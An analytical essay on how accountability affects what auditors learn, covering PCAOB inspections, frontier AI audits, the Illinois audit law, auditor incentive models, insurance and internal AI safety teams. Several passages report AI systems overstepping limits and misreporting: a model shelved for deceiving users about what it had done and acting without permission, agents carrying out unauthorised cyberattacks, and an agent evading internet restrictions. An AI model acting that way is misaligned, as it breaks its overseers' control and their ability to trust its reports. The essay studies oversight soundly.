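Inspections may have a less favourable effect on auditors' knowledge of particular clients. Aobdia found that a critical inspection made clients more likely to leave a large audit firm and made large firms more likely to drop a difficult client. Either way, the firm can no longer use what it has learned about the client. A partner may also lose a client that the firm keeps. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied 3,973 changes of partner at the six largest firms between 2008 and 2014. They found that changes before the end of the maximum five-year term were associated with restatements and inspection findings. A partner who expects to lose a client early has less reason to study its peculiarities, by the reasoning Gailmard and Patty apply to civil servants. But he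 also has a reason to study them if this helps him avoid a finding. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Mandatory partner rotation gives some idea of how much knowledge is lost when an auditor changes. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found that audit hours rose and fees fell after a rotation, and that both changes later reversed. The extra hours are consistent with a new partner having to learn about the client. Firms also used "shadowing" to prepare for the change. On average, the paper found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that new partners noticed things their predecessors had missed. The rest of the team can preserve much of its knowledge when only the partner changes, so changing the whole firm would probably lose more.

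The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy in a more complicated field. A pollution auditor can take a standard reading at an unfamiliar plant, so random assignment sacrifices little knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors who must first learn a client's books. If that takes a new team 300 hours, annual reassignment would use 300 hours a year, while a five-year assignment would average 60. The client could not cut a five-year assignment short, so the auditor would have independence and time to use what he had learned. But he would also have more time to become friendly with the client, and the overseer would still need to check his work.

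### The Board in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the Board, but the Senate removed that part (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). The SEC appoints the Board's members and approves its budget (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back to Basics*, 2026). In January 2026, the SEC replaced four of the five members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the Big Four firm Ernst & Young, as chairman. The Board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4% from the year before (CPA Practice Advisor's *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB*).

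Logothetis calls inspection the most important part of the Board's work and said in April that the Board would revise and modernise it (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The Board has also asked for comments on whether it should formally define audit quality (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting Under Chairman Logothetis*). A definition could help auditors understand what the Board wants, but if it covered mainly visible procedures, it could also strengthen auditors' incentive to concentrate on them.

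In August 2026 the Board published unusually good results for the Big Four. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024, and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that the Board may have become more lenient. Continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and the Board did not explain the sudden improvement. The four firms' reports also had three different dates over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can challenge draft findings before the Board and then ask the SEC to review them, so the delays might mean that the Board, the SEC or both removed some findings. The article describes this as speculation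 about a confidential process. If audits did improve, fewer of the audited companies should have to restate their accounts over the next few years, which would be better evidence than the inspection results.

The inspectors are an agency too, and they answer to the Board and the SEC. If their superiors often struck out well-supported findings, inspectors would have less reason to spend weeks establishing them. This is an inference from Stephenson's models of agencies under review, and no study has tested it on the Board's staff. Weaker inspection might also matter more in the United States than in Gujarat, because American clients can still dismiss their auditors. In the earlier illustration, lowering the penalty from 60 to 40 reduces the value of measuring from 6 to 4 for an auditor the regulator assigns, and from 1 to 0 for an auditor the client can drop.

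## Outside auditors of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies choose most of their outside auditors, as American companies choose their financial auditors, but a public body to inspect AI auditors has been proposed and does not yet exist. No study has measured how accountability affects what AI auditors learn. Theoretical models and evidence from other fields can suggest an answer, but it depends on whom the auditors answer to and what they are allowed to see.

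### Who audits, and what they can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the field as of December 2025. Some assessors are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have found problems that developers then fixed before release. Others are private. METR, a research non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems.

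Most assessors get the same access as ordinary customers, so they can send a model prompts and read its answers. A few also see the model's written reasoning or some internal documents. Developers take part voluntarily, and their contracts with assessors are usually confidential. Developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether anyone publishes it. Assessors depend on developers for access and sometimes for money.

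Brundage and colleagues reserve "audit" for more demanding reviews, in which outsiders use extensive non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices. They propose four levels of assurance. The prices are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Price | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
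| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

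The paper counts METR's review among the first audits at level 1. It recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if developers followed this advice. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, but less about the description of current practice, which is unflattering to assessors.

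The deeper levels matter because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. The public model may be well protected while staff use a riskier one internally. A week after the audit, the developer may connect the tested model to a new tool or loosen a filter. Thieves who copy a model can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved. To understand a frontier AI company, an auditor therefore needs to learn about its staff, computers and decisions as well as its models.

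Brundage and colleagues think the auditor's full report should go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

### What Illinois and the European Union ask for

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Later that month, its law, SB 315, was still the only American AI law with this requirement (DLA Piper, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the law as otherwise very similar to those of California and New York, a common framework that OpenAI has endorsed.

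The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these and related duties.

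The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee must not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises.

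The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. But the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who misses a breach, and it does not license auditors, so a careless one cannot lose a licence. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could strike off an inaccurate auditor even before the reform.

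The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concerns tests of the models themselves. Developers may follow the Code or show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and can demand information, access to a model or its recall.

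Under Appendix 3.5, developers who sign the Code must have independent outside evaluators test their models. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for developers who show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for those who show that they could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable in such a small field, but it may give a developer that dislikes outside testing a reason not to look very hard for an evaluator.

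### Can anyone overrule the auditor?

The Illinois Act gives officials no procedure for replacing an auditor's conclusion, and they normally see only the redacted report. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's manager, they therefore seem unlikely to make an auditor's research redundant. This is an inference from the Act's text, since no audit has yet been done under it. A government institute that tested the same AI model could make that research redundant.

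An AI company usually knows more about its models than any outsider, so it is better placed to investigate them. Brundage and colleagues report that level 1 auditors accept much of what a company tells them without verifying it. If the company has already tested for a danger, an auditor has less reason to repeat the work. If the company can block publication, a finding is also worth less to an auditor who wants to inform the public. No one has measured either effect on AI auditors.

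### Does the auditor decide anything?

At present, outside assessors mostly advise, and the developer decides whether to release a model. An Illinois auditor won't be able to block a release either, but a report that the developer broke its own framework could help the attorney general seek a penalty.

If an evaluator's staff think a model is more dangerous than its developer does, they may study it harder to persuade the developer, like Che and Kartik's adviser. This is an inference, and it depends on the evaluator caring about the outcome, since a firm that cares only about its fee would not have this motive.

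The incentive would change if an auditor could grant or refuse a certificate that a developer needed. An auditor inclined to refuse could then do so without finding much, like the adviser in the earlier illustration who could block a product himself. But the power to refuse would also help the auditor obtain information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, which would encourage companies to provide it.

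### How portable is the auditor's skill?

Some auditing skills transfer between companies. A team good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can use its methods on another company's model, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to notice patterns across clients and spread good practice. Gailmard and Patty's argument for job security should therefore apply less to these skills.

The chance of being rehired should matter more at the deeper levels of audit, where an auditor has to learn how one company approves releases, records its use of computers and keeps track of its internal models. As an invented example, suppose this learning takes $400,000 of staff time and saves $250,000 of work in each annual audit, including the first. An auditor who can expect at most two audits will make the effort only if the chance of being hired for the second is above 60%. If a critical report would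 push the chance below that, an auditor who expects to be critical has less reason to learn than one who expects to please the client. Developers under the Illinois law will be free to change auditors every year, so an auditor can't count on being rehired.

Knowledge of a particular model also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. This gives auditors more reason to invest in methods, which last longer, than in detailed study of any one version.

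Even auditors whose skills transfer between frontier AI companies have only a few companies to sell them to. Independence rules in other industries often treat an audit firm as too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialists in frontier AI could stay below that threshold. The same companies also hire people with these skills. An evaluator's staff may study hard because a developer might employ them later, but that prospect may also make them reluctant to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods between such jobs, but accept that long ones could leave too few qualified auditors.

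### Can an overseer tell a good audit from a poor one?

Current practice suggests that outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of an audit. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set of detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Published accounts of audits often omit the methods, and companies sometimes do not name the evaluators they use.

Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting AI audits by having a second team repeat them with the same access, which would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings. They also want to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But two teams with the same weak method would agree and both be wrong. An overseer could learn more by planting a known fault in a model and seeing which auditors found it, although finding planted faults would not guarantee finding unfamiliar ones.

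Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards that governments approve, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Individual auditors would earn a basic certificate and then specialist ones, for example in biosecurity or in testing whether models pursue the goals their developers intended.

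If such a body could recognise good work, it would probably lead auditors to learn more, as the surprise checks in Gujarat seem to have done. If its inspectors could judge only the paperwork, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model suggests that auditors would spend more time on documents and less on the tests behind them. Both are inferences, because nobody has created the body.

### What a checklist does to new methods

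The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Auditors must also check, among other things, whether the company has complied with its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company writes it. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had fully complied with its framework even if the framework was too weak.

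A fixed list of tests can remove the reward for inventing better ones. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden fault. The standard tests miss it 60% of the time, and a new method would reduce that to 30%. If half of all missed faults later come to light, and each then costs the auditor 100 in fines and lost business, the new method saves the auditor an average of 3 per audit. That saving disappears if an auditor who has run the standard tests can't be blamed for what they miss.

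An auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damage a frontier model might do, so fear of lawsuits could drive auditors away from the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest a legal "safe harbour" for auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practice. This might bring in more auditors, but if it protected everyone who followed best practice, it would also discourage them from going beyond it. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and don't want a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

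Audit checklists can become outdated because official standards often take years to revise, while AI capabilities change within months. But standards that are too loose would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. One proposal is to fix the aims of an audit, let the auditor choose the tests, record in advance what would count as a pass, and widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. Developers would also promise not to train models on an auditor's private tests. Whether this arrangement would keep auditors inventive is untested.

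### When the government cannot tell auditors apart

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government could encourage good audits if it cannot recognise them. Their model has one government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must use an auditor. Each auditor decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. In the main simulations, a good auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a poor one never does. Before any payment from the government, a good auditor loses 1 and a poor one breaks even.

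The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. If an auditor catches the company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to be safe, so they may always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when the auditor is good.

Paying every auditor the same amount would not help, because the poor ones would collect it too. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two schemes. "Adversarial incentives" are a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give auditors these profits:

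| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies adapt. When an auditor buys better tools, its clients start to behave safely, so it catches no one and can't recover the expense. It then stops investing, and the companies return to unsafe practices. A larger bounty doesn't solve this, because the auditor still has no violations to collect it for. Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor is paid for keeping companies safe even when it catches no one, while a poor auditor loses the payment.

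Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly even in the model. If companies behave safely whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns 1.20 and a good one 0.20, so auditors stop investing and unsafe behaviour can return. American financial auditors similarly reduced their hours after clean inspections.

Bova and colleagues simulate auditors and companies that occasionally try something new but otherwise tend to copy more successful peers, to see which behaviour would last. They focus on cases where society would want companies to be safe but competition makes them unsafe. In those cases, many auditors under vigilant incentives end up investing, while those who work for bounties do not.

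This is a theory explored through simulation, not evidence about real auditors, and the 60% detection rate is assumed. An earlier version, Bova, Di Stefano and Han's *Both Eyes Open* (2023), acknowledges that large AI companies may plan ahead more than they copy each other. But the main conclusion doesn't depend only on copying, because the bounty also fails if auditors correctly foresee how companies will respond.

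A more serious limitation is that the government in the model always finds out when a poor auditor has missed something. If it finds out only some of the time, a poor auditor keeps the payment in the other cases, and investing is worthwhile only if the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery is greater than 1. The payment must be above 2 if the government discovers half of the failures, and above 20 if it discovers one in twenty. Bova and colleagues accept that a government using this scheme would have to monitor AI companies itself, and doing so would be hardest for dangers that seldom cause visible incidents.

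The bounty result also depends on companies knowing more about their auditor than the government does, which is plausible because they deal with the auditor every day. If companies couldn't tell how good their auditor was, they couldn't limit their good behaviour to times when they had a good one. A bounty above about 1.67 would then make better tools worthwhile for as long as companies stayed unsafe.

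Better auditing isn't always beneficial in this model. If the risk is low and skipping safety work makes development much faster, auditors may hold back innovation that society wants. Purely for illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that neglecting safety makes development about four times as fast. Under those assumptions, auditing does mainly harm. The conclusion can change if a disaster would also hurt people outside the company, which is true of many of the risks that worry lawmakers.

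Vigilant incentives hold auditors accountable in a way that encourages learning, because the government can punish an auditor for missing a danger but does not replace the auditor's judgement with its own. The Illinois Act provides for neither vigilant incentives nor bounties. An auditor's reputation may still have some of the same effects, both good and bad. Bova and colleagues warn that reputation acts like a bounty if auditors win future work by being known for catching companies.

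### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Some scholars and legislators want private organisations to do more than audit. Under the leading proposals, a government would set a level of safety and license "independent verification organisations" to certify that developers meet it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system. Supporters say that private verifiers work more closely with the technology than any government agency does, and that competition would make them improve their methods.

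*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) describes federal and state efforts to set up outside auditing of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who also report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Virginia is studying the approach.

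Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Competition would then reward leniency, as it did among the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers only if it had the expertise to recognise them. Weil argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to rely on private verifiers.

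The history of financial auditing suggests that this last step doesn't necessarily follow. Checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than doing them all, and PCAOB inspections seem to have improved audits even though companies still choose their auditors. AI verification is a harder case because it lacks the established standards that inspectors of company accounts work from. A government could also keep private verifiers but assign them at random, as Gujarat did. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company. But random assignment would need several qualified teams for each job, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

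Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated a risk and would lose customers if it overestimated it. It could employ the same specialists as a verification organisation. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge AI models itself. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers worried about electricity.

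Suppose an insurer charges a developer $30 million a year, and there is a 10% chance that the developer's controls are badly flawed. Flawed controls carry a 20% chance each year of $500 million in claims. An insurer that knew nothing more would sell the policy and expect to make $20 million. If it could first learn whether the controls were flawed, it would refuse a flawed developer and avoid an expected loss of $70 million. Because there is a 10% chance of this, the information is worth $7 million, several times the price of a level 2 audit.

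Suppose instead that the flaw creates a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average loss to society is still $100 million a year, but an insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose only that much. Its expected claims from a flawed developer are just $200,000 a year, so it would sell the policy whether or not the developer had the flaw, and it gains nothing by learning about the controls.

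Weil accepts this limit but argues that many precautions, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. For the largest risks, he would add public oversight and make all frontier developers share the liability for a catastrophe that one of them caused, much as American nuclear operators do. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The precautions for ordinary losses and catastrophes probably do overlap, but only partly. An insurer could become very good at predicting when AI agents will damage a customer's files and still know little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

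Sceptics also doubt that insurers can price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much data, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. They also would not have to predict the technology years ahead, because they could write one-year policies and reassess a developer after a major training run. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, noting that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. They expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI systems rather than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

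An insurer that hired an outside evaluator would want an accurate assessment, whereas a developer might not. But the insurer might be no better than a government at telling a good evaluator from a poor one. If claims were frequent, it could learn within a few years whose assessments to trust, but it could not learn this from catastrophes that have never happened.

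## Internal safety teams that report to boards or regulators

A frontier AI company's safety staff can often look up facts that an insurer or outside auditor has to request from the company. But the company decides what those staff work on and can dismiss them. No study has measured how their reporting lines affect what they learn, so applying the models of managers, civil servants and advisers to them is an inference.

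### Reporting lines at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Under the framework, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.

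The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Executives can reject the group's advice or decide without its participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. They also choose the group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the executives. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee has regular contact with safety staff. It shares the authority to delay a release with the full board. The 2025 framework adds that the board may reverse the executives' decisions.

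In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will take no part there in any model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI.

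Anthropic has given one safety official more formal power. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve decisions about training and releasing models. If the officer and the chief executive agreed to release a model that might be dangerous, they first had to send their reasoning to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

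Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to internal councils for approval. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds it unclear which of the company's bodies, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The index's panel of seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Those grades also cover company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, so they don't measure reporting lines alone. The index urges OpenAI to end its executives' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may change this, because it was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

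### Advice that executives can reject

A safety researcher who wants to prevent harm gains from finding a fault only if someone acts on it. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault that only a long test would reveal, and she values stopping a faulty model's release at 10. The table shows what the test is worth to her.

| | Executives act on 80% of findings | Executives act on 40% of findings |
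|---|---|---|
| No board review | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Board reverses half of the rejections | 1.8 | 1.4 |

If the test takes her 1 unit of effort, she will run it under attentive executives whatever the board does. Under inattentive ones, she will run it only if the board might take her side. The board's power to overrule increases learning here because the board uses it on the executives, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model the manager can overrule the person doing the research.

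A researcher who can't block a release may also search harder for proof of danger, like the adviser who has to persuade a principal. How much harder depends on what happens if nobody finds any. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability, so someone who fears the model has a strong reason to establish that it has reached that level. After that, the people who want to release it have more reason to study the safeguards, because they need to show that the safeguards work.

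The executives' right to decide without the group could do more damage than their right to reject its advice, because a finding that arrives after the decision has no chance to persuade anyone about that release. If, in half of all cases, executives decided before the long test finished and nobody reversed the decision, every figure in the table would halve.

If a company promises to stop work when tests reveal a certain danger, its safety staff have more reason to look for that danger, because finding it matters more. But the executives who fund the tests also have a reason to hope that nobody finds it. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Weaker promises make a dangerous result less harmful to the company, but also less useful to anyone who hoped it would force a pause.

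Companies sometimes test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results even when doing so could delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first to reach the Critical level.

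### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the results of internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes failing to tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and at times turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

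Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Journal*'s article, says the model was nonetheless better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. So OpenAI gave up a commercially attractive product one day before its annual developer conference.

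This is good evidence that safety tests can change a decision at OpenAI, as they must if they are to be worth anything to staff who care about the outcome. It may also encourage later work, because a researcher who has seen one bad result stop a launch has some reason to expect that the next one will count too, much as Aghion and Tirole's manager can build a reputation for restraint. In response to the finding, OpenAI also plans to investigate what caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

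But we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI's reporting lines made anyone test more thoroughly. The *Journal*'s account attributes the decision to the company and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. If the executives agreed with the testers, nobody had to use a power to overrule anyone. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a test that stopped a launch than about a warning that executives rejected, so one well-known success is weak evidence of how often executives listen.

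OpenAI's executives had unusual reasons to listen that September. Over the summer, hundreds of the company's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. And OpenAI still had a new product to sell, a separate model called GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

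Similar behaviour had not stopped OpenAI from releasing the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its launch. The model carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so they don't show that the released product was equally risky. Still, the different decisions about the two models make it hard for a researcher to predict which results will stop a launch, so she can expect a test to achieve less.

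### Resignations, closed teams and portable skills

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within days of the cancellation. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not careful enough and should work more like nuclear plants or airports (summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear.

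OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was doing more work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that OpenAI holds models back. Robinson could also be right, because a company can act on bad test results and still leave too little time for testing.

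Robinson knew the process from inside, but his complaint is mainly about culture and speed. He describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". A rushed tester learns less because each fact takes more effort to establish, even if her superiors would act on everything she found. In Stephenson's framework, haste makes learning harder, while overruling makes it less valuable. Having a safety team report to the board instead of the chief executive would do little about haste unless the board also slowed the launches. Robinson's essay is also one person's account, written after he had decided to leave, so it can't show whether the colleagues who stayed are learning less.

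A company can also close a whole team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) names eight other researchers who left, including John Schulman, a co-founder.

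The risk of closure harms slow research most. Suppose a team has a 30% chance each year of losing its mandate. It then has an 84% chance of finishing a six-month test, but only a 24% chance of finishing a four-year project. Its members would do better to choose short projects, even if a long one would teach them more. The civil servants in Gailmard and Patty's model make a similar calculation when deciding whether to study a subject that will be useful only if they keep their posts.

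Rival employers will pay more for what safety researchers know than for what most civil servants know. Jan Leike and John Schulman, for example, both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Safety researchers' testing methods, like those of outside auditors, are useful at any frontier AI company, so fear of dismissal should do little to stop researchers from learning them. If anything, researchers may favour work that they can publish and show to their next employer.

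Relationship-specific expertise, by contrast, includes knowing which of a company's internal systems its agents can reach and what its logs fail to record. Several recent incidents depended on that kind of knowledge. According to Mint's account of the cancellation, many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In one, an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, and new monitoring systems flagged it within 15 minutes. A researcher who studied those restrictions for a year would have prevented something important but learned little that a rival would pay for, so she needs some confidence that she will keep her job.

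Confidentiality rules may discourage the same work. OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety team that autumn, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. A company that holds dangerous models needs such rules, but if staff became afraid to open files outside their own projects, they would be less likely to notice a gap between two teams' controls.

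### What executives tell a strict board

A board needs information to know when to use its powers. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) models a board whose directors both advise the chief executive and monitor her. She has information that the directors lack. If she shares it, they can give her better advice, but they are also better able to take over the decision.

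Suppose a chief executive values the board's advice on a safety problem at 3 and control of the decision at 8. If she told a friendly board about the problem, it would take control 10% of the time, so telling it would gain her 2.2. A strict board would take control half the time, so telling it would leave her worse off by 1, and she keeps quiet. The strict board then never intervenes, because it doesn't know about the problem. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendlier to management. The incentive to keep quiet is weaker if one board advises and a separate one supervises, as in some European countries.

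The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model already has the information. With safety tests, executives decide how much testing to pay for, and an executive who would not want the board to see a bad result may prefer that nobody produces one. A strict board could therefore reduce what the company knows as well as what the board hears, though Adams and Ferreira do not model the decision about how much to test.

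OpenAI's arrangements could have this problem because company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is also in regular contact with safety staff, which gives it a second source of information. How much this helps depends on whether the staff can speak without executives present and whether they believe the directors will protect them afterwards.

An expert director such as Christiano gives better advice. If that advice were worth 5 to the chief executive instead of 3, she would gain 1 by talking even to the strict board. But experts may also feel more confident about stepping in. If they took over 70% of the time, she would lose 0.6 by talking and would again keep quiet. Keeping quiet would be harder, however, because an expert can notice that a standard test is missing from a briefing.

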